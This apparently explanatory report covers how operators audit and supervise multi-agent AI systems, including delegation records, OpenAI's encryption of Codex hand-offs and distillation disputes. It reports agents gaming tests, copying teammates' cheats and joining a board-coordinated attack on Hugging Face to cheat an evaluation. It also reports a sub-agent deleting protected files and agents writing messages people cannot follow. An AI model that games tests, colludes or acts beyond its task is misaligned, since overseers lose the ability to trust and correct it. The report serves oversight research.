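| Delegation: an agent passes on a task | An error spreads down the chain | Task, its sources, permissions passed on, result |

Each record lists the transfer's inputs and outputs, with an identifier and fingerprint for each piece of information. To investigate a forbidden action, an auditor looks up its inputs, finds the transfer that produced each one, and repeats this back to the origin. The trail might lead from the action to a saved memory, and from there to a web page with planted instructions. A compaction record on that trail might show that a summary omitted the user's rule against the action.

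For the login job, the delegation record's list of what the orchestrator passed to the third sub-agent would not include the payments team's note. A reviewer could see the omission from identifiers alone, but would have to read the note to know that it mattered. The harness keeps full texts in a separate store with restricted access.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults of six kinds. Their software found the exact origin in 98.3% of the faulty runs from the full records, compared with 16.7% from a log of tool calls and 10.8% from traces in OpenTelemetry's format. Without the lists of inputs and outputs, the full records' rate fell to 48.3%. The harness took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to write seven of the eight kinds of record, and 82 to write the eighth, compaction. These times exclude checks that need a model, such as whether a summary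 still expresses a restriction in different words.

The researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records are designed to reveal, so the 98.3% shows that the design works as intended, not that it would explain most real failures. The removal test is more informative because it suggests that knowing which information led to which is more useful than any other group of fields. The records are likely to help less when every transfer works correctly but the orchestrator writes a bad instruction, because someone then has to read the instruction and judge it.

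### Causal and legal responsibility

The decisive step is the one that, if changed, would have prevented the failure. Finding it doesn't settle who is responsible for the damage. Legal responsibility also depends on who had a duty to prevent the failure, what they knew and what they could reasonably have foreseen. Moral responsibility raises similar questions, including whether it is fair to blame a developer for relying on a tool that its provider sold as suitable for the job.

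The login record shows that the orchestrator wrote a vague instruction and left out the note. The orchestrator can't pay compensation, but the developer, the company or the provider might owe it to an injured customer, depending on their contracts and the law. The developer approved the job, the company didn't mark its shared files, and the provider supplied a model that writes careless instructions. The record can provide facts for deciding who owes compensation, such as what the developer asked for and which permissions the company granted.

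The two kinds of responsibility partly overlap, because TraceElephant's rule already depends on duties. Its annotators can blame a checker only if they know that checking was the checker's job. A record of each agent's assigned role therefore helps establish both kinds.

Shah and Kathrotia also distinguish technical attribution from legal or organisational responsibility. According to a mathematical analysis they cite, no rule for assigning responsibility in a team of people and agents can meet four basic requirements at once if the team's combined autonomy exceeds a certain threshold and its members influence each other in a loop. According to the same analysis, audits and oversight can't solve this problem unless someone also limits the team's autonomy.

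## Using the record while the agents are running

A person supervising a run must decide whether to let the next step happen before knowing whether anything will go wrong, whereas someone investigating a failure can work backwards from the damage. The supervisor therefore needs a record that arrives before the action takes effect and is short enough to read in time, as well as a way to stop the work.

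In the login job, the third sub-agent started at 10:04:10 and deleted the files at 10:09:31, so the developer had a little over five minutes to notice the vague instruction. An ordinary trace normally logs a span only when the work ends, so it would have shown this hand-off after 10:11:52, more than two minutes after the deletion. A live record therefore needs an entry when each hand-off begins.

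Length matters because agents produce records much faster than people can read them. If a job involves 10,000 tool calls and 40 hand-offs, a supervisor needs about 14 hours to read the tool calls at five seconds each, but 20 minutes to read the hand-offs at 30 seconds each. It is therefore sensible for supervisors to focus on hand-offs, as long as they can read the text.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo its work. In OpenAI's agent sessions, the main agent and its sub-agents share one file system, so when a supervisor stops a sub-agent that has damaged a file, the file stays damaged for the other agents.

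### Before a sub-agent starts

It is easiest to intervene before the sub-agent starts, when there is nothing to undo. The supervisor needs the instruction text, the permissions that go with it and the person's original request. In the login job, seeing "Clean up the integration tests" next to permission to delete files might have been enough to make the supervisor question the instruction. The orchestrator's context would have revealed the payments team's note, but it is too long to read at every hand-off. Software could shorten it to a list of the files that the orchestrator opened but didn't pass on.

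Existing products don't always offer a chance to intervene this early. A developer who runs a multi-agent session through OpenAI's interface can receive a live stream of events that identifies each new sub-agent and, in a separate entry, the agent that requested it. The stream also shows when an agent messages, waits for or interrupts a sub-agent. But OpenAI's guide describes no approval step before a sub-agent starts, and the stream may omit the text of messages. Six sub-agents can run at once by default, so several may be working before anyone has read about the first.

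An operator with its own harness could require approval for hand-offs that include a right to delete, to pay, or to send something outside the company. Holding back every hand-off for approval would waste much of the time that parallel work saves.

### Before a risky action

The next chance comes when a sub-agent is about to use a tool. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's controls on its own staff's use of Codex. A sandbox limits where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and Codex generally needs approval to go beyond those limits. It can reach expected websites freely but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Separate rules allow common harmless commands and either block specific dangerous ones or hold them for approval.

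The sandbox alone would probably not have saved the login tests, because the deleted files were inside the project the sub-agent had permission to change. A rule that holds deletion commands for approval would have stopped this one, and the approval request should then have listed the six files next to the instruction.

A Codex user can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second choice saves time, but the user loses the chance to review later actions of the same type. A developer who had approved a sensible deletion for the whole session might never have seen a request about the six files.

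To interrupt people less often, OpenAI also uses an AI agent as a reviewer, to which Codex sends the planned action and some recent context. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and even high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. In a hierarchical system, this judgement depends on how far back the context goes. The developer asked for updated tests, and the orchestrator added the words "clean up". A reviewer that received only the sub-agent's recent context could mistake the orchestrator's wording for the user's permission. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the context includes earlier hand-offs.

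### When the result comes back

The files were already gone when the third sub-agent reported back, but the developer could still have restored them from a backup, stopped the orchestrator from merging the changes, or kept other agents from building on them. To step in at this point, a supervisor needs to see the sub-agent's message alongside a list of its changes that comes from the harness or the file system. Most developers would find it odd to see six deletions listed next to the message "Integration tests updated".

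A developer can use OpenAI's session records to find out which agent ran a command. The developer's software looks up the turn (the stretch of work that the command belongs to) and reads a field that identifies the sub-agent. If the field is empty, the main agent ran the command.

In the stream, a completed entry for creating or waiting for a sub-agent means only that the harness performed that action. The sub-agent may still be working, so a dashboard that treats the entry as the end of the task could show a finished job while the sub-agent is still deleting files.

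### How OpenAI monitors its own use of Codex

OpenAI's security team reads its Codex logs soon after something suspicious happens. Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but staff still have to work out why. OpenAI therefore exports more detailed logs from Codex. These logs can include users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and network requests that the system allowed or blocked.

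When security software reports that Codex has done something unusual on a computer, an AI agent reads these logs and compares the original request with what Codex did and which approvals it had. The agent sends its analysis to the security team, which uses it to distinguish between expected behaviour, harmless mistakes and activity that needs a closer look. OpenAI also uses the logs to find out how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts staff, which helps it adjust the rules.

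Using a model to read the logs is a reasonable way to handle their volume. But the process begins with an alert, after the suspicious event has already happened, and deleting files inside a project is so common in programming that it might not trigger one. The events OpenAI lists also don't include hand-offs, so with only those events, its AI agent would have the same difficulty as the developer in the login case.

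Outsiders can rarely check how well a company monitors its agents. But in October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report, including examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A supervisor who watches each agent separately can miss behaviour that agents pick up from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

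Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A supervisor who read an agent's actions without the record it opened would see the cheating but not what prompted it.

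Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was marked as accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. Removing a rejected cheat from the record might also help, but Vaid didn't test that.

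The effect varied between models. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It also varied between tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

These agents were teammates sharing a record, with no orchestrator above them, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about hierarchical systems. One comparison is closer to a hand-off. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%, so short notes passed on little of the tendency to cheat.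 An orchestrator that copies its whole conversation to a sub-agent might pass on more, which gives supervisors some reason to check the context passed on as well as the task.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, summarises an investigation that METR and Redwood published in August. Agents running in OpenAI's evaluations found a shared message board and used it to coordinate their work, including an attack on Hugging Face that they hoped would help them cheat in an evaluation. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined in because helping the group seemed useful. The agents came to use words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" as commands. A supervisor would have needed the messages on the board to understand why an agent had stopped or changed course.

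### Messages that people can see but not follow

Live supervision also depends on whether people can understand the messages in front of them. In September 2026 Emergence, a New York AI company, published results from eight simulated towns, each with ten AI agents. Seven towns used a different model each, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had jobs, memories and more than 120 tools, and the simulation lasted 16 days. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reported how many of the agents' messages the researchers couldn't understand:

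| Model in the town | Share of messages the researchers couldn't understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Approaching 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | Below 5% for almost the whole run |

In the first three towns, the share rose sharply within days. The town that ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day. Agents coined expressions that other agents adopted. Agents in the GPT town used "clean null" 863 times. It came to mean a confirmed absence of a signal, which they treated as evidence in its own right. In the mixed town, a "cold read" meant an independent check to settle a dispute.

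The Guardian also covered the findings. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on the Guardian's article, reports that Emergence's executive chair, Satya Nitta, said observability is not the same as understandability. An operator could store every word of every hand-off and still be unable to tell, in the minute available, whether to stop one.

The evidence doesn't support the claim of a secret language in headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown that the agents invented a whole new language or hid their conversations on purpose, and that Emergence ran each town only once. SmarterArticles describes the messages as compressed English. One Claude agent called a document "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time",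 which makes sense only once the reader knows that "cold hands" are independent reviewers.

That is reassuring for an investigator, who can search earlier messages for the meaning of a phrase, but it helps a live supervisor much less. A glossary from another job may not help either. In a December 2026 paper, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Baronchelli and others tracked names that agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages. Few of the names became shared, and in follow-up experiments separate groups of agents settled on different ones. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had seen, so the risk of private slang is probably highest in long-lived teams with a common memory. The third login sub-agent worked for less than eight minutes, so it had little chance to pick up any.

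Pressure to be brief also makes messages harder to read. In the *GlossoGen* (2026) experiments, agents with plenty of time had no need to depart from English. When time was tight, the most successful runs contained messages that most people would struggle to decode, and not only because of abbreviations. Operators who limit the length or time of hand-offs to save money may therefore make them harder to supervise, in addition to the loss of restrictions that Wang and colleagues found.

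*GlossoGen* measured how far messages had moved from English by how improbable they were under a language model trained on English. An operator could use a similar score to pick out strange hand-offs for a person to check. It would catch garbled text more easily than a phrase like "cold read", which is ordinary words used with a new meaning.

Another option is to have unclear messages rewritten before anyone acts on them. *Emergence World* (2026), the company's earlier paper on its simulation, describes an AI administrator that checks the agents' proposals for new laws or tools and asks them to clarify any that are unclear. A harness could do the same for hand-offs that involve risky permissions. The test should be whether a person could follow the message, since another model might understand the shorthand and let it through.

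## How OpenAI's Codex came to encrypt instructions between agents

In June 2026, OpenAI began to encrypt the instructions that an orchestrator gives its sub-agents in Codex. Many users' logs now contain ciphertext in place of these instructions, and only OpenAI has the key, so these users can no longer read what the orchestrator told its sub-agents. This is the best-documented case of an operator losing part of a delegation record, because the part of Codex that runs on the user's computer is open source and anyone can inspect changes to its code.

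### The route of an encrypted instruction

Codex's harness is a program that runs on the user's computer and keeps its log there, while the models run on OpenAI's servers. When an orchestrator delegates, its instruction travels from the servers to the harness, which starts the sub-agent by sending the instruction back. Before Codex began encrypting these instructions, the harness received each one as ordinary text and stored it.

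An encrypted instruction takes the following route, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source*:

1. The orchestrator's model writes the task on OpenAI's servers.
2. The Responses API, the interface that connects Codex to the models, encrypts the task.
3. The local program receives the ciphertext and stores it in the log. It has no way to decrypt it.
4. To start the sub-agent, the local program sends the same ciphertext back to the API.
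5. The servers decrypt it and give the sub-agent's model the readable task.

Both models therefore work with unencrypted text, which OpenAI's servers handle at both ends. The encryption hides the text only from the operator and anyone who obtains the operator's files. Codex has to keep the ciphertext because, as OpenAI explains, it resends earlier messages and tool calls with each new turn of a conversation.

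The change covers `spawn_agent`, `send_message` and `followup_task`, so users can't read an orchestrator's later corrections either. A log entry that would previously have read "Review the authentication changes and report regressions" now contains ciphertext. OpenAI also removed the previews of encrypted tasks from Codex, so the missing text is deliberate rather than a display fault.

### What the developer can still see

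Most of the record survives. Codex users can still see which tools a sub-agent used, the commands it ran and their output, the code it changed and the result it returned. The Multi-agent guide from OpenAI, which covers developers' own applications and not Codex, includes an example of an encrypted hand-off. Adapted to the login job, the main entry might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "multi_agent_call",
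  "action": "spawn_agent",
  "arguments": {
    "task_name": "integration_tests",
    "fork_turns": "none",
    "message": "enc_..."
  },
  "agent": { "agent_name": "/root" }
}
```

The developer can see that `/root` started the sub-agent, what it named the task, and that it passed on none of its own conversation. The sub-agent could therefore have learned of the payments team's note only from the encrypted instruction, from a later message, or by opening the note itself. The developer can't tell whether the instruction mentioned the note.

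In OpenAI's example, the sub-agent's message back to the orchestrator is also encrypted, but its author and recipient are readable. The developer's application does receive some other text that sub-agents write during the run. It also receives calls to the developer's own functions in readable form, because it has to carry them out.

A summary of the orchestrator's reasoning might have given a hint about the instruction, but OpenAI doesn't support reasoning summaries in Multi-agent. OpenAI also turns on compaction automatically for each agent separately. In Codex, compaction replaces older context with another block of ciphertext, and the local program can't determine what the block preserves. After a long job, a developer may therefore not be able to tell whether the orchestrator still had the payments team's note in its context when it wrote the instruction.

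The stored ciphertext has some value as evidence because OpenAI could decrypt an old instruction if it still had the key and agreed to. However, its guide doesn't mention any way for an operator to request this.

### Hidden reasoning and hidden instructions

Codex already kept the model's reasoning from users by sending it to the local program in encrypted form, as OpenAI documented in May 2025. Users could still read most other text, including the tasks that agents gave each other. The AI Agent Index, a survey of agent products, listed Codex's execution traces as visible but summarised, and noted an optional transcript mode.

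*Codex Is Still Open Source* distinguishes text that helps a model think from text that directs another agent to act, a useful distinction for auditing. When an agent works alone, a reviewer who can't read its reasoning can still compare its commands with the user's request. When an orchestrator delegates, the instruction it writes is its action, so hiding the instruction hides what the orchestrator did. Compaction is harder to classify, because a summary that drops a user's restriction can also change what an agent does next.

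The loss affects routine work as well as investigations. Many teams keep standing instructions for their coding agents in an `AGENTS.md` file. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* points out that a team that edits this file can no longer see how the edits change the way an orchestrator divides a job. A security team also can't check whether an orchestrator has put a password or an internal address into a sub-agent's task.

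### The releases of June and July 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 June | OpenAI merges the change, titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads" |
| 8 June | Codex 0.138.0 brings the encryption to users |
| 13 June | Ignat Remizov files a complaint on GitHub, the site that hosts the Codex code |
| 14 July | Codex 0.144.4 makes the encrypted protocol the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra |
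| 21 July | Codex 0.145.0 includes work to stabilise the protocol |

The complaint itself, *Regression* (Remizov, 2026), gives the merge date and places the problem in versions after 0.137.0, which fits the June release. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* gives the date of the complaint and the details of the July releases. The July dates are less certain. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a 9 July complaint about sub-agents running under Sol with the new protocol, so some users may have had the protocol before 14 July.

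At first, users could avoid the encryption because it applied only to a new delegation protocol, MultiAgentV2, and OpenAI left the older one unchanged. But according to The Decoder, the setting that turned off the new protocol had no effect with GPT-5.5 for a while, until OpenAI apparently moved that model back to readable messages. By then Codex required encryption for Sol and Terra, the larger GPT-5.6 models, so a developer who wanted a full record of each hand-off had to give up the stronger models. Instructions from Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, were still readable.

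Several developers also reported hand-offs that failed because the system couldn't decrypt the task, in some cases even when both agents used the same model. When this happens, the operator can't read the task to find out what the sub-agent should have received.

Hyrax describes a separate change that is easy to confuse with the encryption. A setting called `hide_spawn_agent_metadata` removed four options from the orchestrator's delegation tool: the sub-agent's type, model, reasoning effort and service tier. Sub-agents then inherited the orchestrator's configuration, so a team that had planned to give simple tasks to cheaper models ended up running Sol for everything. Unlike the encryption, the setting does not limit what the operator can read. The complaint about the setting had 145 votes of support after five days.

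### Remizov's proposal

Remizov is chief technology officer of Zolvat, a payment service. The complaint calls the change a regression, meaning an update that breaks something that used to work, because it removed the readable record of tasks. Remizov didn't ask OpenAI to abandon encryption. The proposal, as described by Vaughan (2026), in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, has four parts:

- The sub-agent continues to receive its task in encrypted form.
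- A separate field contains a readable copy of the task for auditing.
- Codex saves the copy in the session log, the history and the trace.
- The same rule applies to first tasks, messages and follow-ups.

Remizov also built a modified version of Codex to demonstrate the idea. An operator can choose encrypted delivery, encrypted delivery with an audit copy, or plain text. The orchestrator's screen shows the readable task, and the sub-agent's history shows who sent it. The record is kept when a user closes a session and resumes it later. Remizov limited each message to 8 KiB, or roughly 1,300 words of English. Most instructions would fit, but one with a long specification pasted into it might not.

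The local program can't decrypt the ciphertext, so the servers have to send the readable copy along with it. The proposal therefore depends on the copy matching the encrypted text, which the operator can't directly check.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI gave no reason for the encryption when it merged the change, and The Decoder reported in July that the company still hadn't explained it. Outsiders suspect that OpenAI wants to stop competitors from training on the instructions or to avoid storing readable text on its servers.

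Accounts of OpenAI's reply to Remizov differ. Citing the trade publication InfoWorld, *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, dated 25 July, reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the requested changes because "the protocol remains under development". Two days later, Vaughan (2026) wrote that the complaint was still open and had received no official response. Both accounts could be true if the contributor wasn't speaking for the company.

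While the protocol is unfinished, OpenAI can reasonably delay offering a permanent audit interface, since it might have to redesign it a month later. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI removed readable text that the older protocol had provided.

### Ways around the encryption

The simplest solution in July was to use Luna for multi-agent work, or to turn off the new protocol on a model that respected the setting. Remizov's unofficial version of Codex was another option, but it could fall behind on security fixes.

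*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* also recommends a setting that requires the developer's approval before a sub-agent starts, and claims that the approval request contains the readable task. This is probably wrong for encrypted hand-offs, because the servers encrypt the task before the local program receives it, so the program has no readable copy of the task to put in the request.

Sub-agents' output is still readable, so a developer could tell each one to begin by restating its task. That would help with debugging, but a sub-agent that misread its task could repeat the mistake in the restatement.

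Developers who build on OpenAI's API have a better option, which is to leave Multi-agent off and give the orchestrator their own function for starting sub-agents. Their application then receives the task as a readable argument and can log it before the sub-agent starts. But they then have to write the software that starts, schedules and stops the agents, which Multi-agent would otherwise supply.

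### The GPT-6 models and enterprise customers

OpenAI's Multi-agent feature in the API still encrypts messages between agents when used with the newer models. In July, when the feature covered only the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI defined an agent message as an item that "carries an encrypted message from one agent to another". The November edition of the guide keeps that wording and adds GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra to the list of models. The feature still covers every GPT-5.6 model, so a developer who chose Luna for its readable hand-offs in Codex shouldn't expect readable hand-offs in the API.

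The evidence about Codex itself is less direct. Codex received its ciphertext from the same API in July, so it probably still encrypts hand-offs with at least some GPT-6 models. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists "transcript controls" as an addition in version 0.169.0 (13 November), but its summary doesn't mention instructions between agents.

Enterprise customers don't appear to have received a readable version either. In autumn 2026 OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, first to individual Pro subscribers and later to businesses, enterprises and schools. The announcement explains how the owner of an enterprise workspace can give staff access to the model, but doesn't mention access to hand-offs. According to OpenAI, administrators can impose settings that users can't override on the Codex desktop app, command line and code editor extension. If OpenAI offered audit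 copies, a company could use such a setting to require them on every computer.

### Agent sessions and Claude Code

Reviewers may be able to read more in OpenAI's agent sessions, where OpenAI supplies the harness. In an October guide with examples for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that message entries contain the text sent between agents "when available". It warns that "the stream does not provide a full conversation transcript", but says developers can inspect saved items and turns, including each sub-agent's history.

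A live supervisor may therefore miss an instruction that an investigator can find later. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the saved history always includes the exact task, so an operator who relies on that history should run a small test job to check.

Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, kept a separate transcript of each sub-agent on the user's computer and deleted it after 30 days by default, according to its documentation in early 2026. Operators could also write hooks, small programs that Claude Code runs at set points in a job. A hook that ran before a delegation received the sub-agent's task as readable text and could block it. In the login case, a hook could have saved the words "Clean up the integration tests" where the agents couldn't access them and delayed the delegation until the developer had read them. Anthropic may have changed these features since then.

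| Product and date | Text of the instruction | Other evidence for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, July 2026 | Ciphertext | Commands, output, code changes and results |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | Readable | The same |
| OpenAI's Multi-agent, November 2026 | Ciphertext | Sender, recipient, type of action, task name and how much context the orchestrator passed on |
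| OpenAI's agent sessions, October 2026 | Sometimes in the live stream, possibly in the saved history | Sub-agents' identifiers, delegation actions and saved turns |
| Claude Code, early 2026 | Readable, even before the sub-agent starts | A transcript of each sub-agent, for 30 days by default |

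## Distillation and trade secrets as reasons to hide hand-offs

Outsiders suspect that OpenAI encrypts hand-offs in Codex to stop competitors from training models on them. A provider could also claim that its way of dividing work is a trade secret. Both are good reasons not to publish hand-offs, but weaker reasons to hide them from the operator whose files the agents are changing.

### How distillation works

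In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AI companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission. The process usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs.
2. The teacher answers them, and the developer saves each task with its answer.
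3. The developer trains the student to give more probability to the words the teacher wrote.
4. The developer may then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

The third step has a simple objective. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If x is the task, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer and θ stands for the student's adjustable numbers, the training minimises

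L(θ) = −[log p_θ(y₁ | x) + log p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term gets smaller when the student gives a higher probability to the teacher's token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the teacher wrote "Keep shared tests" and the student gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The student would write the whole phrase 1% of the time, and the loss is about 4.6. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the student would write it 20% of the time, and the loss falls to about 1.6.

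*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models trained on maths problems did better with distillation followed by reinforcement learning than with either method alone. Distillation widened the range of problems the models could solve in at least some attempts, and reinforcement learning then made them solve those problems more reliably. This matters for any defence against copying, because it means the copied data doesn't have to be perfect. Later training can correct many of its faults.

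### Hand-offs as training data

For a hand-off, x would be everything in the orchestrator's context and y would be the instruction text. The login job would supply three such examples, one for each sub-agent. Together they would show how a strong model divided the job, what it told each sub-agent and what it left out. The finished code shows none of this directly. *TraceForge* (2026), a paper on training with artificial reasoning, similarly argues that a model's reasoning gives a student more to learn from than its final answers do.

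The fields that make a delegation record useful for auditing also make it useful as training data. A record that links each instruction to its context and result would let someone copying the system train only on the hand-offs that led to good work.

This is still an argument by analogy. No one appears to have trained a student model on another company's hand-offs and published a measurement of the improvement. A capable lab can also train its own orchestrator by rewarding it when the whole job succeeds, so stolen hand-offs might save it time but give it nothing it couldn't develop itself.

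### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

The most detailed public account of unauthorised distillation comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Abilities sought |
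|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Almost four-fifths | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |

The MiniMax campaign is the most relevant to hand-offs, but Anthropic didn't specify whether "orchestration" meant giving work to sub-agents or just coordinating tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

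The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an honest developer with a busy coding agent could easily reach. Anthropic identified the campaigns from patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts. A provider can't easily tell from a single account or hand-off whether someone is trying to copy its model.

Anthropic made larger accusations later in the year. In a letter to US lawmakers, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and raised the figure for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. Alibaba's main target was Claude's written reasoning on tasks that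 included software engineering and long agentic jobs.

According to the September report, SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Services that pass users' requests on to AI models had logged the exchanges and sold them. An operator that sends its agents' traffic through such a service could be exposing its delegation records without knowing it. Providers therefore have some reason to worry about readable records even when the operator is honest.

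The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published its account, and Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation.

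The Chinese government has replied more directly. On 8 September, US agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US took action against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

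A September commentary on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, argues that Anthropic uses the phrase "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract by training on a model's outputs, opening accounts under false identities, and secretly forwarding users' requests to another company's model. Hiding text can help only with the first. To stop fake accounts, a provider has to check who its customers are.

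The accusations are fairly good evidence that some labs collect Claude's outputs on a large scale, especially since US agencies have made similar accusations, but they are poor evidence of how much the labs gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure, because a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse and working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

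### Decoy tools and signed summaries in Claude Code

Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code at the end of March 2026. The code contained two measures that would make recorded sessions less useful for training.

The first was a set of decoys. Claude Code asked Anthropic's servers to add definitions of nonexistent tools to the model's prompt, so that a student model trained on the data would learn about fake tools. The feature worked only if Anthropic had turned it on, and only in Anthropic's own command-line program with a direct connection to Anthropic.

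The second measure replaced the text the model wrote between tool calls with a summary and a cryptographic signature. Anthropic's servers could use the signature to restore the original text for the model on later turns, but anyone recording the traffic would get only the summary. In the March code, this measure applied only to Anthropic's own staff.

*Security Deep Dive*, another analysis of the code, describes a third measure, which obscures the output sent to developers' own programs. It says all three measures were off in the public build. They probably had little effect on customers' logs at the time. But by September, Anthropic had reported that Claude summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, partly to make stolen transcripts less useful.

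Decoy tools that the provider adds to a model's prompt could mislead an auditor about what an agent was able to do. If a log contained the full prompt, the auditor might think that the third login sub-agent had a tool for restoring deleted files when no such tool existed. If the log contained only what the developer's computer had sent, its list of tools would be right, but the auditor couldn't explain why an agent had tried to use a tool that wasn't on the list. The provider could prevent both problems by giving auditors a list of the decoys.

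Signed summaries would cause a different problem, because a summary can omit a restriction, as the short hand-offs did in Wang and colleagues' tests, and a signature doesn't show that the summary is accurate. But an orchestrator in Claude Code delegates by making a tool call, and this measure didn't change tool calls. A reviewer of the login job would still have seen the instruction "Clean up the integration tests", but not the orchestrator's remarks on why it was delegating. Codex's encryption hides the instruction itself.

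### What a copyist can learn without the text

Someone trying to distill Codex can't read an encrypted instruction but can still see the commands and results around it. No study has tested how much a student model could learn about delegation from these. Results from several 2026 studies of a similar question, about hidden reasoning, suggest that hiding text makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it.

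*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) acknowledges that developers can distil a model from its visible answers alone, but argues that reasoning makes the copying substantially more effective because an answer shows only the final result of the teacher model's work. By the same logic, an orchestrator's instructions would be more useful than its sub-agents' results to someone copying the system.

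However, someone copying a model can replace its hidden reasoning with an artificial version. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), researchers generated training data from a model's answers, with or without short summaries of its reasoning. According to *The Secrets of Model Distillation Offense and Defense*, a commentary on this work, one student model's score on a maths test rose from 68.4% to 76.0%, and a larger student model's rose from 13.0% to 52.4%. *TraceForge* notes that artificial reasoning sometimes worked better than the original, but the same method gave weaker results in coding, where the style and format didn't match. This exception matters because coding agents are among the main users of hierarchical delegation.

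Javaheri and colleagues tested the effect of further training on distilled models. They used a teacher whose full reasoning they could read, and distilled it into two copies of a small student. One copy learned from the full reasoning, and the other from a version that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. The second copy was worse immediately after distillation, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the harder problems. They found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

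They also tested a defence that changes a teacher's wording to spoil it as training data. Even the mildest version made the teacher 10% less accurate, which would probably be too much for a commercial product. Students trained on mildly or moderately spoiled text did worse at first but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. Only the strongest version caused lasting damage, and it made the teacher 86% less accurate.

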